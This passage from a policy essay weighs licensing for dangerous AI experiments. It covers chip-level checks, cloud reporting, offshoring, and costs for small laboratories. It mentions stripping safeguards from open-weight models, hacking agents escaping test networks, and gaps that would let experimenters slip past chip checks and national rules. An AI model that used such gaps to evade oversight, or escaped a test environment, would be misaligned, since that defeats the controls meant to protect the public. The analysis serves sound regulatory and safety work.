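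Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards using a few chips, without paying for the original training. A licensing system could therefore restrict a dangerous ability to licence holders for only months after its public release, unless it also covered the main open-weight developers. There are few of these developers, so an agreement among governments might cover them. Policing everyone who had already downloaded a model would be hopeless.

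Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, compares these users to pirate radio stations. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he recalls one station made up of a laptop and a cheap transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. The FCC finds such stations by driving around with equipment that traces the signal.

A pirate radio station gives away its location by broadcasting, but someone who tests hacking agents on a private network sends out no such signal. The authorities would probably learn of the experiment only if the agents escaped, a colleague reported it or the experimenter published the results. The penalty would therefore have to be high enough to deter people despite the small chance of being caught.

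These objections are weaker against a three-licence system than against a plan to stop the spread of AI. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents came from work by large, well-known companies, which have a great deal to lose and would apply for licences. These companies also have unreleased models that nobody can download. A rule that made their experiments safer would be useful even if some amateurs ignored it, just as hospitals need hygiene rules even though people can treat wounds at home.

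### Checks built into chips

O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulating advanced chips could help find unlicensed work. Data and methods are easy to copy, but advanced chips are physical objects that only a few companies can design and make. High-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so rules for them would barely affect the rest of the industry.

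Their report, which draws on an August 2024 workshop, describes several ways to build checks into the chips. The last column of the table lists what each would miss if a regulator used it to enforce licences for experiments.

| Check | How it would work | What a regulator could learn | What it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Location | The chip produces reliable evidence of where it is | Whether someone has moved it to an unapproved site or country | A person who uses an approved chip from abroad |
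| Record of use | The chip provides a verifiable account of the computing it has done | Whether a project exceeded its compute limit | A small experiment with dangerous agents |
| Size of the cluster | Encrypted connections restrict how many chips can work together | Whether someone has assembled enough chips for a large training run | Work on eight chips |
| Offline licence | The chip runs only if it holds a valid digital permit | Whether its owner had permission to use it | A permitted chip used for a forbidden test |

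These checks would work best for large training runs. None would show whether a test network has an open connection to the internet, which is what went wrong in Anthropic's tests. A regulator would need logs and inspectors to detect one.

The checks also need more development. Owners might tamper with the chips, and some owners could have a government's resources. Companies fear the records would reveal trade secrets, and governments might misuse them for surveillance. Changes to chip designs take a long time to reach data centres, where older chips without the checks would remain in use. Customers have linked large numbers of gaming chips to train AI, against the manufacturer's terms, and a rule limited to data-centre chips would not cover them.

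Reports from data centres could start sooner, because they need no new hardware. Cloud companies already measure what each customer uses to bill them. They could check the identity of anyone who rents more than a set amount of computing power and ask for a project licence number. Kapoor and Narayanan are right that lowering the threshold as training gets cheaper would eventually turn this into surveillance of ordinary businesses. A high threshold would avoid that but would miss small experiments.

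### Moving the work abroad

In the February debate, Kearns warned that strict British rules could push animal testing into countries with lower standards, where the animals would suffer more and British inspectors could do nothing. The minister shared the concern. Moving an animal laboratory takes new buildings, trained staff and a supply of animals, whereas a company that already has chips and colleagues in another country can move an AI experiment there in minutes.

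Britain is in a weak position to act alone. If it licensed frontier experiments and the United States did not, an American company's London office could ask colleagues in San Francisco to run the test. Britain could require a licence for anyone who directs an experiment from British soil, wherever the chips are, but the company could put someone in America in charge. Britain could also bar unlicensed companies from selling to British customers. Companies would take that threat more seriously if the European Union joined in.

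An American licence would reach much further, because most of the leading developers are American. Moving all their staff and chips abroad would be slow and expensive, and the United States restricts exports of advanced chips. But O'Gara and colleagues cite evidence that large numbers of chips have reached restricted countries anyway. The licence also wouldn't cover the Chinese developers of open-weight models such as DeepSeek V4-Pro.

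Competition from abroad limits how much delay a licence can impose. The best closed models are four to seven months ahead of open-weight models at hacking. If reviews delayed every new American model by eight weeks, the closed models would lose between a quarter and a half of that lead. Most project reviews would not delay a release, especially if companies applied early. The government could also reserve the longest reviews for the few experiments most likely to harm outsiders, since the companies running them would have the weakest case for hurrying.

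### Would licences protect the largest companies?

Wheeler mainly objects that licences enrich those who already have them. The FCC oversees more than three million licences to use radio frequencies. Wheeler says broadcasters gradually got rid of the duties attached to theirs, such as promoting competition and a diversity of voices, but kept the protection from rivals. He still wants a new federal agency to set and enforce AI standards, but thinks those standards should apply to everyone, not to a few holders of a "golden ticket".

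Part of the harm he describes comes from scarcity. Two stations cannot use the same frequency in the same place, so licensing one excludes the other, whereas a regulator could license any number of AI laboratories that met the standard. Kapoor and Narayanan worry about concentration for another reason. If thousands of apps depend on one company's model, a security flaw in that model affects all of them, and the company gains great influence over what people read and believe. They also see the companies' lobbying for licences as an attempt to capture the regulator.

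The companies' later behaviour does not fit that last charge very well. Altman asked Congress to introduce licensing in 2023, but two years later he wanted rules that would not slow his company down. Still, a large company can dislike a rule even if it hurts smaller rivals more than it hurts the company itself.

Fixed costs are the clearest way that could happen. Keeping one supervisor on duty at all times takes five licensed people, which a developer with 1,000 would hardly notice but which is a quarter of the licensed staff at a start-up with 20. If the regulator also copied the animal system and raised nearly all its money through a flat fee for each person, the fee would be about £10,000 a year in the low case and £25,000 in the high case. The start-up would then pay between £200,000 and £500,000 a year before applying for any project licences.

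Waiving fees for small laboratories would be cheap. If the 40 smaller laboratories in the high case each had 20 licensed people, they would make up only 8% of the licensed workforce. The ten large developers could cover the small laboratories' fees for an extra £2 million each.

Exempting small laboratories from the licences themselves would be a mistake for the same reasons as exempting universities, and the exemption might also cover contract testers such as Irregular.

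Small laboratories could instead share the expensive parts. A university or the AI Security Institute could run a licensed test site with a closed network, complete logs and a supervisor on duty day and night. A start-up would rent time there for its dangerous experiments. It would still need personal licences for its staff and a project licence for the work, but it would not have to build and guard its own network.
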